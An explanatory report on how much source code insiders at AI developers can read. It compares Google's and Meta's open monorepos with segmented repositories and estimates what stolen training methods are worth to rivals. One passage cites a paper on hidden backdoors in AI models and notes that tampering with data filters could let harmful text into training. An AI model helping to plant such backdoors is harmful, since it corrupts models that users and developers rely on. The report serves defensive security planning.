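# Single shared codebases or segmented repositories: how much source code each insider at an AI developer should be able to read

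## Repositories, read access and the need-to-know argument

A company with thousands of programmers has to decide how much of its source code each of them may read. Google and Meta let nearly every engineer read nearly all of it. Other organizations split their code and show each person only the parts their job requires. For companies that build the most capable AI models, this is a security question as well as an engineering one, because their code may reveal how to train such a model, and anyone who can read it may be able to take it to a competitor or a foreign government.

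### How companies store code

Programmers keep source code in a version-control system, which is software that records every revision of every file. An ordinary file system maps a file's name to its contents. Google, in the version-control chapter of its book on software engineering, describes version control as an extension of that mapping:

VCS(filename, time, branch) => file contents

A repository consists of a project's files and their history. A branch is a parallel line of development. Most projects treat one branch, the trunk, as the official version, and its newest state is called the head.

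An engineer adds to a repository by making a commit, a set of changes that the system records as one unit. A clone is a copy of the repository, normally with its whole history. In Git, the dominant system today, engineers usually begin work by cloning, so anyone with permission to read a repository tends to end up with a complete copy on their laptop, and the copy remains if the permission is later withdrawn. The history can also expose secrets, because a password deleted from the current version of a file remains in earlier versions. Microsoft (2021) therefore searched historical branches as well as current ones for live credentials after intruders had read some of its code.

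A build turns source code into a program that can run. Most builds combine the program's own files with dependencies, which are libraries of code that other people wrote. The program uses a library through its API, the set of functions that outside code can call.

### What makes a repository a monorepo

A monorepo is one repository that holds the code of many projects. Brito, Terra and Valente (2018), in *Monorepos*, reviewed 23 sources, most of them blog posts and talks, and found this to be the most common definition. Some monorepos are small, such as the one that holds the related packages of the open-source project Babel. Arguments about insiders concern company-wide monorepos, which hold most of the code a large company has ever written. Meta's *Sapling* (2022), which announced the company's version-control software, reported that its internal repository held tens of millions of files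 and tens of millions of commits.

Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues (2018), in *Advantages and Disadvantages of a Monolithic Repository*, a case study of Google, used a stricter definition with five properties:

- Centralization: a single repository contains the code of multiple projects.
- Visibility: every engineer in the organization can view and search the code.
- Synchronization: engineers commit to the head of the trunk, so everyone works on the newest version.
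- Completeness: any project in the repository builds only from dependencies that are also in the repository, in whatever version stands at the head.
- Standardization: one shared set of tools governs how engineers build, test, browse and review code.

Four of these describe how a company stores code and works on it, but visibility is a decision about permissions. Under a strict reading of the definition, a company that closed a tenth of its monorepo to most staff would no longer have a monorepo, even if its storage, builds and tools stayed the same. Google only approximately meets the condition, since almost all of its engineers can see almost all of the code, according to Jaspan and colleagues. It is clearer to use "monorepo" for the storage alone and to describe the permissions separately.

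### One repository or many, open or closed

An engineer who had worked on developer tools at Google, and then at LinkedIn with its many repositories, similarly argued in Code Simplicity's *What is a Monorepo, Really?* (2022) that most of what people value in a monorepo has little to do with the number of repositories. The feature that depends most on a single repository is the atomic commit across projects, in which an engineer changes a library function and every program that calls it in one step. Searching all the code at once does not require a single repository, because a search tool can cover many. A single repository can also restrict read access. In Subversion, an older version-control system, an administrator can make a directory, or even a single file, unreadable to all but a few people.

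So a company makes two choices, and they give four combinations.

Meta is the clearest example of a single repository open to all developers. Kadluczka, an engineer there, writes in *What it is like to work in Meta's (Facebook's) monorepo* that the repository contains most of the company's code and that any Meta developer can search it and read both the code and its history.

Google has a single repository with closed parts. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (Potvin and Levenberg, 2016) describes access control lists, which are kept on the server and specify who may read or change individual files. Google uses them to restrict important configuration files and business-critical algorithms. All full-time engineers could still see over 99% of the files, so in practice Google was much closer to Meta than the phrase "closed parts" suggests. A company could also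 want a single repository with much of it closed. In *git, monorepos, and access control*, Coiner (2018) asked Git's developers to support this on behalf of the chip designer AMD. US export-control law bars some AMD employees from seeing the designs of its processor cores, and contracts limit which employees may see data from third parties.

Microsoft has many repositories and a policy of opening them to staff. Microsoft (2020) calls this "inner source", which means using open-source development practices and making source code viewable within the company. Microsoft gives no figure for the exceptions, so its statement is less precise evidence than Google's 99%. Open-source projects on GitHub go further, with separate repositories that anyone can read.

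The last combination, many closed stores, is harder to document from the inside. Google's Android code is a partial example. Google keeps it in Git, outside the main repository, and had divided it into more than 800 repositories by 2016. Ævar Arnfjörð Bjarmason, a Git developer, wrote in a reply to Coiner that some parts of Android are off limits to some Google employees and partners, and that Google enforces this by keeping those parts in separate repositories. His remark does not make clear how many of the 800 were closed, or to whom.

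How code is divided into repositories and who can read it are separate choices in principle, but the first makes the second easier or harder. Separate repositories can have separate lists of readers from the start, whereas Google's book warns that adding such lists to a monorepo requires continuing customization and maintenance. It says a true monorepo suits an organization whose projects all have the same secrecy, legal, privacy and security requirements, which becomes less likely as the organization grows. Potvin and Levenberg likewise thought that the model would work badly where groups hide large parts of the code from one another. Kadluczka argues that closing off code works against the purpose of a monorepo, while moving a sensitive project elsewhere deprives it of the shared infrastructure. Google's book suggests a compromise, a "virtual monorepo", in which tools join separate repositories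 into one apparent whole so that a top-secret project can stand apart and still use common libraries, though the book adds that no particularly smooth example had yet been seen.

### Four powers over a file

It helps to distinguish four kinds of access to source code: reading a file, changing it, approving other people's changes to it, and building with it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) distinguished permission to read from permission to write.

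Google separates permission to read code from permission to change it or build on it. Most of its developers may read a file almost anywhere in the repository and propose a change to it, but an owner of that directory must approve the change before it enters the repository. In 2011 Google began to make new APIs private by default, so that other teams could not build on them until the owners marked them as suitable. The aim was to prevent unwanted dependencies, and the code behind a private API could remain readable. Conversely, where a company distributes a library in compiled form, as Jaspan and colleagues note is usual with multiple repositories, another team can build with it without ever seeing the source.

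Whether read or write access matters depends on the harm. To plant a flaw in a product, someone has to change a file and get the change past a reviewer, but read access is enough to steal a method. In 2020, for example, intruders viewed source code at Microsoft through an account that had no permission to modify anything.

### Need-to-know, least privilege and exposure

Segmented repositories restrict reading by need-to-know, a rule that comes from government secrecy. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines need-to-know as a decision by an authorized holder of information that the recipient "requires access to specific official information to carry out official duties". The decision concerns a particular person and particular information, so general trustworthiness is not enough to justify access. In a company, the person's current work takes the place of official duties. A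 compartment is a body of information with its own list of people allowed access, and a closed repository or directory can serve as one.

Least privilege is the broader engineering principle that a person or program should hold only the rights its task requires, and should give up any extra rights once the task is done. It covers all four powers, whereas need-to-know concerns only reading. For example, an engineer reviewing a library might need permission to read it but not to change it. Real systems are often too coarse to follow the principle exactly. A company that can grant access only to whole repositories will grant more than some tasks require.

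An insider here is any employee, contractor or program with legitimate access, or anyone who has taken over one of their accounts. The definition includes programs because they do most of the reading. At Google, automated build and test systems generated most of the roughly 500,000 requests per second that the repository served on an average workday.

Exposure is the confidential code that one account can read at a given moment. Suppose an AI company has three engineers and four directories. The `website` directory is public. `payments` handles customers' bills, `trainer` contains the program that trains the company's models, and `recipes` contains the settings for each training run.

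| Directory | Confidential files | Engineers whose work requires reading it |
|---|---|---|
| `website` | 0 | Ada |
| `payments` | 200 | Ada |
| `trainer` | 300 | Ben, Chloe |
| `recipes` | 50 | Chloe |

If everyone can read everything, each engineer has an exposure of 550 files. Under need-to-know, Ada's exposure falls to 200 files, Ben's to 300 and Chloe's to 350. An intruder who steals Ada's password gets the billing code but nothing about training. Chloe's exposure falls by little more than a third, and her account can still read both directories that a competitor would want most. Segmentation therefore protects a secret much better against people far from it than against those who work with it every day. It also makes debugging harder. When a training run crashes only under certain settings, Ben can no longer look them up and has to ask Chloe.

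Exposure is the most an account could take by reading, and the actual loss may be far smaller. Microsoft found that in nearly all the repositories its intruders reached, they ran searches and viewed only a few individual files. They went further in a small number of repositories, in some cases downloading code for components of Azure, Intune and Exchange. Counting files is also a crude measure of exposure, since the 50 files in `recipes` could easily be worth more than the 200 in `payments`.

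### The argument for segmentation

The case for splitting an AI developer's code by need-to-know rests on four premises.

1. The code holds secrets whose loss would do serious harm.
2. Insiders take what they can read, so narrower access would limit the loss.
3. A company can enforce limits on reading.
4. The limits cost less than the losses they prevent.

Support for the first premise depends on which secrets the code contains and how much an outsider would gain from them. Microsoft said in 2020 that it does not rely on the secrecy of source code to keep its products secure and assumes that attackers know the code, but this does not settle whether a competitor could profit from reading it. SC Media, in its coverage of the same intrusion, said source code can include encryption keys, intellectual property and unique algorithms. A company can replace a stolen key, but a competitor that has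 learned a method will still know it. For AI developers, the main candidates for valuable secrets in code are algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods, settings and engineering that make training cheaper or models better. These differ from model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which let someone run the model without knowing how it was trained.

Court records, leaks and companies' own investigations provide evidence on the second premise. The premise makes one claim about what insiders do and another about what would have happened under tighter permissions, and a theft can support the first without supporting the second. If an engineer copied files that their job required, need-to-know restrictions would not have prevented the theft. The leak of code from the Russian internet company Yandex in January 2023 shows how hard this can be to judge. According to TechRadar's *Yandex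 denies it was hacked, says rogue employee to blame for breach*, Yandex blamed a former employee, and the files appeared to cover many of its main products, including email, cloud storage and payments, but not its anti-spam rules. The leaker may have lacked access to those rules or chosen to leave them out, and we would need to know the account's permissions and the person's duties to tell which. Known cases are also a skewed sample because they exclude thefts that nobody noticed.

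The third premise is technical, and the evidence is how version-control servers, search tools and build systems behave when a user lacks permission. Showing that a read limit works is harder than showing that it fails, because one alternative route to the text is enough to defeat the limit. Even if a server denies access to a file, the user may be able to read the same text through a search index or an old clone.

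For the fourth premise the relevant evidence is measurement of how engineers use open code, such as the survey and tool logs that Jaspan and colleagues collected at Google, together with some estimate of the losses. The comparison has a simple form. Let *p* be the yearly probability that an insider takes confidential code under open access, *L* the harm if that happens, *r* the share of the expected harm that read limits would remove, and *C* their yearly cost in slower work and administration. Segmentation is worth its cost when

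*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

The first premise concerns *L*. The second concerns *p* and how large *r* could be if the limits worked perfectly, and the third concerns how much of that *r* remains in practice. All four quantities can differ between directories, so the inequality may hold for a company's training recipes but fail for its billing code.

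## Default read access at Google and Meta

Google and Meta are the best-documented cases of companies letting nearly every engineer read nearly all their code, because engineers at both have published descriptions of their shared codebases. Google's account is precise, but it dates from 2016 and its main figures are from January 2015. Meta's accounts run up to October 2025, but none gives a figure for how much of the code engineers can read.

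### Piper in January 2015

Google built its own version-control system, Piper, because it could find no commercial or open-source product that scaled to a single repository of that size. For more than ten years before that, it had relied on one main copy of Perforce, a commercial system, running on a single machine. Piper spread the repository over ten data centers. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* gives these approximate figures:

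| Measure | January 2015 |
|---|---|
| Files of all kinds | 1 billion |
| Unique source files | 9 million |
| Lines of code | 2 billion |
| Commits in the history | 35 million |
| Size | 86 terabytes |
| Commits by people, per workday | 16,000 |
| Commits by automated systems, per workday | 24,000 |

The first number is much larger than the second because it includes deleted files, copies made for releases, configuration files and documentation. Google's developers changed about 15 million lines of code every week, roughly the size of the entire Linux kernel at the time. More than 25,000 developers, about 95% of those at the company, shared the repository. The figures predate Gemini, Google's current family of AI models, by years, so they show how Google's default worked then but not who reads its AI code today.

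### Reading through a cloud workspace

Most developers accessed Piper through Clients in the Cloud (CitC), which made the entire repository look like an ordinary folder on their computer. They could open any file in it without first downloading a copy of the repository. When a developer edited a file, CitC saved the new version in that person's workspace and displayed it in place of the shared one. Each workspace stored only the edited files, fewer than ten on average.

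CitC protects against insider theft better than Git does, because files stay on Google's servers until someone requests them, and the server can check permission and record the request each time. After a Git clone, the server has no record of which copied files the engineer opens. If Google withdrew an engineer's access to CitC, files the engineer had never opened should have become unreachable. The protection was incomplete because Piper also let developers keep workspaces on their own machines. In 2016 over 80% of users were on CitC, so up to a fifth may have worked locally instead.

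CitC also widened access by letting developers look at one another's workspaces, which saved unfinished work in the cloud as a series of snapshots. Once an engineer committed a change, all other developers could see it immediately. A team that worked out a valuable new method in an open directory would therefore have shared it with the whole company by its first commit, without anyone deciding to do so.

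### Access lists, logs and purging

Potvin and Levenberg describe source code as one of Google's most important assets and say security was a key consideration in Piper's design. Piper checked each file's access control list and logged every read and write.

Engineers sometimes commit sensitive data by mistake, and an ordinary deletion leaves it in the history. Piper's administrators could purge the file, then check the read log to see whether anyone had opened it before the purge. The mistake was harmless if nobody had; otherwise, the administrators knew whom to ask. Purging the file from the server would not, however, remove copies people had already made.

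A read log could expose an insider who was copying code in bulk, but only if Google counted each account's reads separately and compared them with that account's normal activity. An engineer who opened each of the nine million source files once would have generated only about as many requests as Piper handled in 18 seconds at 500,000 a second. The article mentions the logs only in connection with purging, so it is unclear whether Google made such comparisons in 2016.

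### The files that Google closed

Potvin and Levenberg describe the closed part of Piper as "a small set of highly confidential code" that most developers could not view or propose changes to. They do not say which business-critical algorithms it contains.

The article's figure of over 99% for the files open to all full-time engineers does not by itself put a useful limit on how much source code was closed. One percent of a billion files is ten million, which is more than the number of unique source files in the whole repository. The article's description of the closed code as a small set is better evidence that the amount was modest. Neither statement shows what share of Google's valuable secrets was open, because a company that closes its most sensitive files first can protect a good deal of value by closing very few. The figure also covers only full-time engineers, and the article does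 not say what contractors or employees outside engineering could read.

Even Google, the standard example of an open codebase, applied need-to-know to the code it valued most. An AI developer therefore has to decide how much of its code to close, and Piper is evidence only about closing a small part. Potvin and Levenberg warn against a model where "large parts of the codebase are private or hidden between groups", but they do not say how large a part would be too much, and Google had never run Piper that way.

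### Why Google kept the rest open

Google settled on a single repository in 1999, when it moved its code from an older system, CVS, to Perforce. Its early engineers considered one repository strictly better than several, though they did not foresee how large it would become. As the cost of maintaining it rose, Google's leaders occasionally reconsidered and each time decided to keep it. Potvin and Levenberg give engineering reasons for the single repository and do not weigh them against the risk of theft.

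One reason is large refactoring, which changes the structure of code across many projects at once. To remove an old function from a common library, for example, the maintainers must find every program that calls it, rewrite each call and check that nothing breaks. At Google they usually did this in two phases. They first made a large change that was compatible with the old code, then deleted the old pattern once nothing referred to it. For the first phase, a search-and-replace or a more sophisticated tool produced a single large patch. Another tool, Rosie, split the patch along directory lines, tested each piece separately, sent it to the directory's owners for review, and committed it once it had passed both. Some of these efforts changed half a million variable declarations or function calls in hundreds of thousands of files.

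The second phase is safe only if no callers are left. The repository recorded every dependency, so the maintainers could prove that none were left before deleting the function. If some callers had been in files that neither they nor their tools could read, they would have had to keep the old function indefinitely, ask each team with closed code to search it for callers, or delete the function and see what broke.

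Google's compiler team relied on being able to see the whole codebase. A new version of a compiler, which translates source code into a program that can run, can break code that worked before. The team could see how everyone at Google used each programming language and fix problem code before a release, which let it release new C++ compilers more than 20 times a year. When it found a type of mistake that the compiler should reject, it searched the entire repository, corrected the existing cases and then turned on the new error. It also used data from nightly builds of all the code to tune the compilers' default settings. Partly because of this work, Google's Java programs spent less than half as much processor time on garbage collection (the automatic recovery of unused memory) in 2015 as in 2014.

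These benefits are substantial, but only a few specialists and their programs need to read everything to provide them, not all 25,000 developers. Potvin and Levenberg count it as an advantage that teams of specialists could do such work for the entire company. A company could therefore keep much of the benefit by giving its compiler team and refactoring tools access to a directory that is closed to other engineers. The drawback is that those accounts would have the highest exposure in the company, so an intruder would gain the most by stealing one.

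Other reasons do apply to ordinary engineers, who need to find out whether a library already exists and see how to use it. A library's author also often needs to see how other teams call it. At Google, some teams wrote no separate documentation because they expected colleagues to read the code. This saved effort, but readers came to rely on internal details that the authors had never meant to support and later had trouble removing. The missing documentation also makes openness hard to reverse, since a company would have to write it before closing those teams' code.

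Google kept the code for Chrome and Android in Git because both teams collaborated with outside partners and open-source developers. In these cases, Google separated the repositories to give more people access. The 99% figure covers only Piper, so it excludes both projects. Google also considered moving the rest of its code to Git, but decided against it because it expected to have to split the repository into thousands of pieces to get reasonable speed.

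### Meta's monorepo

Meta, then called Facebook, faced a similar choice. Kadluczka recounts that its engineers ran a simulation in 2013 and found that basic Git commands would take 45 minutes within a few years if the repository kept growing at the same rate. Git's developers were not interested in supporting such a large repository, but the developers of Mercurial, a rival system, were more receptive. According to Meta, splitting the repository was "out of the question" because the company would have lost simple dependency management and the ability to make broad changes quickly. Over the next decade, it turned a Mercurial extension into its own system, Sapling.

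Sapling has three parts. Engineers use the client to make commits and look through the history. The server, Mononoke, stores the code. EdenFS, a virtual file system, shows engineers files that are not yet on their computers. Meta explained in 2023 that EdenFS appears to check out the entire repository in a few seconds but downloads a file only when someone opens it. Sapling likewise fetches old versions from the history only when an engineer asks for them.

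Meta's design resembles Google's in that an engineer sees the whole tree but stores only a small part of it locally, and every file has to come from the server at least once. The server can therefore refuse or record the request. Google has described both for Piper, but Meta has not said in its articles on Sapling whether its server does either.

Kadluczka's 2024 account is the fullest public source on what Meta engineers can read. He works on a subset of projects but can reach all the code in the repository from his editor, through web tools or on the command line. Engineers can trace a bug through every layer of a product, regardless of which team owns it, and they frequently change code that other teams manage. They can start work on an unfamiliar project without talking to its owners or reading its "out-of-date wikis". Kadluczka gives this as a reason for Meta engineers' productivity,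 but he offers no measurements.

His account is limited evidence about the closed part. The monorepo holds only "most" of Meta's code, so an unknown amount is elsewhere, and he discusses sensitive projects without saying how Meta handles its own. If a company keeps a project in a separate repository and tells only its team, an ordinary engineer may not know it exists. Google's figure is stronger evidence, despite its age, because it comes from an article about the whole system.

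### Moving code into the monorepo in 2025

In an October 2025 article, Meta still described its engineering teams as working in one large monorepo with a single main branch. The article introduced directory branching for teams that need to maintain several versions of their code. An ordinary branch copies the state of the whole repository, so a team that creates one to keep its own project stable also gets a fixed copy of everyone else's code, which soon becomes outdated. Some teams had avoided this by copying their directories by hand, but then had to apply each fix to both copies. With directory branching, Sapling, Meta's version control system, makes the copy, records where it came from and uses that record to merge later changes between the two.

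The new method, directory branching, was partly meant to help teams bring code in from Git. A team with several active branches could not always combine them before the move, so directory branching let it bring them along and combine them afterwards. Meta was also developing a lighter form of migration, in which the monorepo links to an outside Git repository and loads its history on request.

This work was making it easier to put more code in one place. The article does not discuss permissions, but when a Git repository with its own list of readers becomes a directory in the monorepo, only the monorepo's server can limit who reads it. If the server has no rule for that directory, the move opens the code to everyone. Directory branching also puts the same code at two paths, so a rule that closes one path would have to cover the copy as well.

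Meta's public releases do not make clear whether its server can enforce such a rule. Meta's *Sapling SCM*, the public introduction to the source code, describes the client, Mononoke and EdenFS without mentioning any way to stop a user from reading a particular directory. This is weak evidence that Meta has none. The document also says that Meta runs Mononoke and EdenFS in production but does not yet support them for outside use. A notice with the public version of Mononoke, which still uses the company name Facebook, says that some functions are missing because parts of the internal system were hard to extract. Meta could have detailed read restrictions that it has never published or documented.

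### AI code in 2025 and 2026

For AI security, it matters more whether either company has made an exception for its most advanced models. Neither appears to have said publicly which employees may read the code that trains them. There is no published counterpart to the 99% figure for Gemini at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, or for the work of Meta's superintelligence teams. Both companies may have restricted access to this code years ago, or large parts of it may still be open to thousands of engineers.

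Press reports describe growing secrecy at Google DeepMind, but mainly toward outsiders. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, which summarizes Financial Times reporting, describes tighter rules on publishing research, which led some scientists to leave. The laboratory acknowledged the change, which followed its 2023 merger with Google Brain, another Google research group. Teams working on commercial Gemini products also got more access to resources than research teams did. A company that stops publishing its methods presumably thinks they are worth protecting, but it can still show them to all its own staff.

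Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* relays a report by The Information that Google wanted models its own engineers could use to write code, and that this required training them on the company's internal code. Google cannot release those models to the public. This restriction implies that Google regards the code as confidential, but it does not show who inside the company may read the code or use the models.

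The group of people who work on Gemini has been changing. In August 2026 Google told employees that some teams would move out of DeepMind and into its corporate structure, according to two sources who spoke to CTech. A reorganization like this would force a company with strict need-to-know rules to revise many of its access lists, which an open repository makes unnecessary. Potvin and Levenberg counted flexible team boundaries among the advantages of Google's model.

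The known limits at Meta apply to tools. Mann reported in *Internal Docs Show Meta Putting Limits on Claude and Codex, Fearing Distillation* (June 2026) that internal guidelines for Meta's applied AI engineering division strictly limit how its engineers may use two outside coding assistants, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The concern was that employees would rely too heavily on these products while building Meta's replacements for them. An engineer could follow the guidelines fully and still have read access to the entire monorepo.

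A separate incident that month did involve internal access, but to data about employees. Meta had begun in April to collect detailed records of workplace activity to improve its AI systems. It paused the project after the data became visible across the company, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026). The incident shows that sensitive internal material at Meta could become visible company-wide as recently as 2026, but it doesn't show who can read Meta's training code, because data and source code can have different permissions.

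## Whether AI developers' source code holds secrets worth protecting

The case for restricting who reads an AI developer's code depends first on what a reader could learn from it and use somewhere else.

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Post-training then makes the model useful, partly through reinforcement learning, in which a program sets the model tasks and rewards success. Together, the two stages produce the model's weights. Someone who steals only the code must still train a model, but can reuse the code's methods for later models.

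Trade secrecy is the usual legal protection for source code in the US. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out three conditions: the information must not be generally known, its secrecy must give the holder economic value, and the holder must take reasonable precautions to keep it secret. Information that others can readily work out does not qualify. An AI developer's repository therefore contains both trade secrets and published methods, sometimes in the same file. The requirement to take precautions also gives a company a legal reason to limit who reads its code, even if the limits prevent no theft.

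### What the code contains

The table lists the main kinds of code and configuration at an AI developer. The last column gives rough judgments, not measurements.

| Code or configuration | What a rival would gain | What the rival would still need | How soon it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model architecture: how a model's layers and calculations fit together | A design that learns more from the same computing power | Data and computing power | About a year, or sooner if someone publishes a similar design |
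| Training recipes and hyperparameters: the settings engineers choose before a run | Settings that work at large scale, without the failed runs | Data and a great deal of computing power | Months, as each new model needs new settings |
| Data mixtures and filters | Better training text from the same raw material | Raw text and computing power | A year or more, since a filter also works on newer text |
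| Reinforcement-learning environments: tasks with programs that grade the answers | Ready-made training for skills such as coding | A pretrained model and computing power | Months, once models solve most of the tasks |
| Chip-level kernels: small programs that run a model's calculations on a particular chip | Faster training on the same hardware | The same kind of chip | One chip generation |
| Cluster software: programs that spread a run over many chips and recover from failures | Fewer stalled or ruined runs | A very large cluster | Several years |
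| Product code: apps, billing and the tools around a model | Features, and any passwords left in the files | A model to put behind it | Weeks or months |

None of this requires the original developer's weights, but most of it requires large amounts of computing power (compute), so a competitor or government with its own data centers would benefit far more than a small company.

Some of the most valuable secrets in a codebase can fit on one line of a configuration file, such as a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more text. An engineer could remember such a rule after reading it once. Developers followed a rule that called for too little text until 2022, when researchers found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, a rule called Chinchilla scaling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues,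 2025) estimates that this correction made training about 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 levels of compute.

The history of a configuration file may be worth as much as its current version, because it shows what the company tried and dropped. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Finding out which ones fail takes large, expensive experiments. A rival who could read the results could skip those experiments.

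Data filters are also sensitive because they help keep harmful text out of training. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden backdoors in AI models, calls for protecting both the confidentiality and the integrity of these filters. An attacker who can change a filter could replace it with a less accurate one, and even read-only access would presumably reveal what kind of harmful text would get through.

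The best evidence that reinforcement-learning environments are valuable is what companies pay for them. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data-related costs, which include environments. It also cites an estimate that a single post-training method is usually equivalent to a 5× to 30× increase in training compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from figures OpenAI released in November 2026 that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

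### Estimates of progress in training methods

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of about 3× or 4× a year, one of them from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Epoch AI's best guess is about 10× a year for pretraining and post-training together, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16× to 60× a year for the compute needed to match a capability someone else has already reached.

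Fast progress makes this year's methods worth much more than last year's. It also means a stolen method loses its value quickly, because the thief would soon have discovered or read about something as good anyway.

These estimates include gains that a thief could not get from code alone. Epoch AI attributes much of the measured progress to better data, and much of the rest to a few methods whose benefit grows as developers train larger models. Gundlach and colleagues changed one component of a small model at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of these changes reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and the saving was about the same at every size they tested. They found evidence of benefits that grow with scale in separate experiments, which compared the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with the older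 LSTM. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Two older changes, Chinchilla scaling and the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. The figure depends on extrapolating from small experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger, which Epoch AI considers a serious weakness.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the effects of data and model design separately. They took a public dataset and a public model recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on different combinations. At their largest scale, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. This suggests that code for selecting data deserves at least as much protection as code that defines the model. Patel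 and Han caution that careful filtering may matter less for large models, and that the main value of model research was to make very large runs possible, a benefit that a comparison of small models cannot measure.

Both studies used public methods, so they cannot show how much a company's unpublished methods add. OpenAI's November figures come closer, because they describe the company's own models. They report pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token in the text, take the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then average the negative logarithms over all *N* tokens:

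loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Lower is better.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. OpenAI may have found much better methods, but the figures do not prove it. Raschka wanted to see the same results plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs.

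gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, the post argues, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and trained larger models. Even on this account, OpenAI had valuable methods that its released models did not yet use. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that such a stock of unused methods would grow if companies agreed to limit their models but kept doing research, and that someone could leak or steal it.

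The companies treat even summary results as sensitive. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the post that released OpenAI's figures, acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's own loss curve and noted that AI companies rarely share such data. A loss curve shows how good the models are but not how to build them, so the code behind it should be worth considerably more to a competitor.

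### The price of one method

Suppose a company finds a way to halve the compute that pretraining needs, and keeps it secret. A factor of two is realistic. Gundlach and colleagues use it for mixture-of-experts, a published design in which each token passes through only part of the model. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes the cost of frontier training runs as approaching $1 billion. If the whole cost rises and falls with compute, a method that cuts compute by a factor *f* saves this much on a budget *B*:

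*B* × (1 − 1/*f*) = $1 billion × (1 − 1/2) = $500 million

A rival that spends $100 million on a run would save $50 million. For a company that cannot buy enough chips at any price, for example because of export controls, the method would be worth as much as doubling its pretraining chips.

A rival that trains small models may save much less. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a method improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a run that uses 100,000 times as much compute. By the formula above, the method would save 9% of the small run's budget and 75% of the large run's.

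The gains from different methods can also overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested, the total gain was 7.9×, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7×. A rival that already uses good public methods may therefore gain less from a secret method than its separately measured gain suggests.

Time provides another way to price the method. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor *g* every year, a method worth a factor *f* moves a rival forward by 12 × ln *f* / ln *g* months. For a factor of two:

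| Yearly progress (*g*) | Head start from the method |
|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 months |
| 10× | 3.6 months |
| 60× | 2.0 months |

One stolen method would thus save a rival a few months. A whole repository could contain several such methods, but because they overlap, the total time saved would be less than the sum of what each would save alone.

*L*, the harm in the first section's inequality, can differ from the rival's saving. The company that lost the method can still use it, but losing some of its lead may cost it more or less than $500 million. If a hostile government gets the method, most of the harm may fall on people outside the company.

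### Methods compared with weights

*Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in the series Situational Awareness, argued early on that foreign governments would want to steal algorithmic secrets as well as model weights. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says these secrets matter because they could let others train powerful models with fewer resources and could unlock new capabilities. It adds that companies increasingly leave these methods unpublished, and that protecting them is probably more neglected than protecting weights.

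Weights are a better target than methods for a thief who wants a strong model now. AI Frontiers argues that stealing a finished American model could be far more attractive than building one, given the cost of training and the limits on chip exports. But weights become outdated, and a thief who cannot train a successor must steal again to keep up. Methods are worth more to an organization that already has chips, data and skilled staff. The strongest competitors have all three, so stealing methods may be about as valuable to them as stealing weights.

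Methods are also harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a guide that Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) wrote for the US research organization RAND, explains that insights are spread across an organization and can leak through conversations or a visible screen. They still consider the problem manageable, and think most leading developers may already take many of the basic precautions.

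### Getting the knowledge without the code

A secret is worth stealing only if the rival could not soon learn it some other way, and many good methods are public. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, lists many published techniques for pretraining and post-training. One of them is Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training). The comment puts its gain at about 2×, the same as the gain from the secret method in the example above. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which every record-setting entry is fully documented.

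The two largest gains that Gundlach and colleagues found also came from published papers. This is strong evidence that public knowledge has mattered a great deal, but it comes from a period when companies published more. A discovery comparable to Chinchilla scaling might now stay inside one company for a year, and studies of public methods would miss it.

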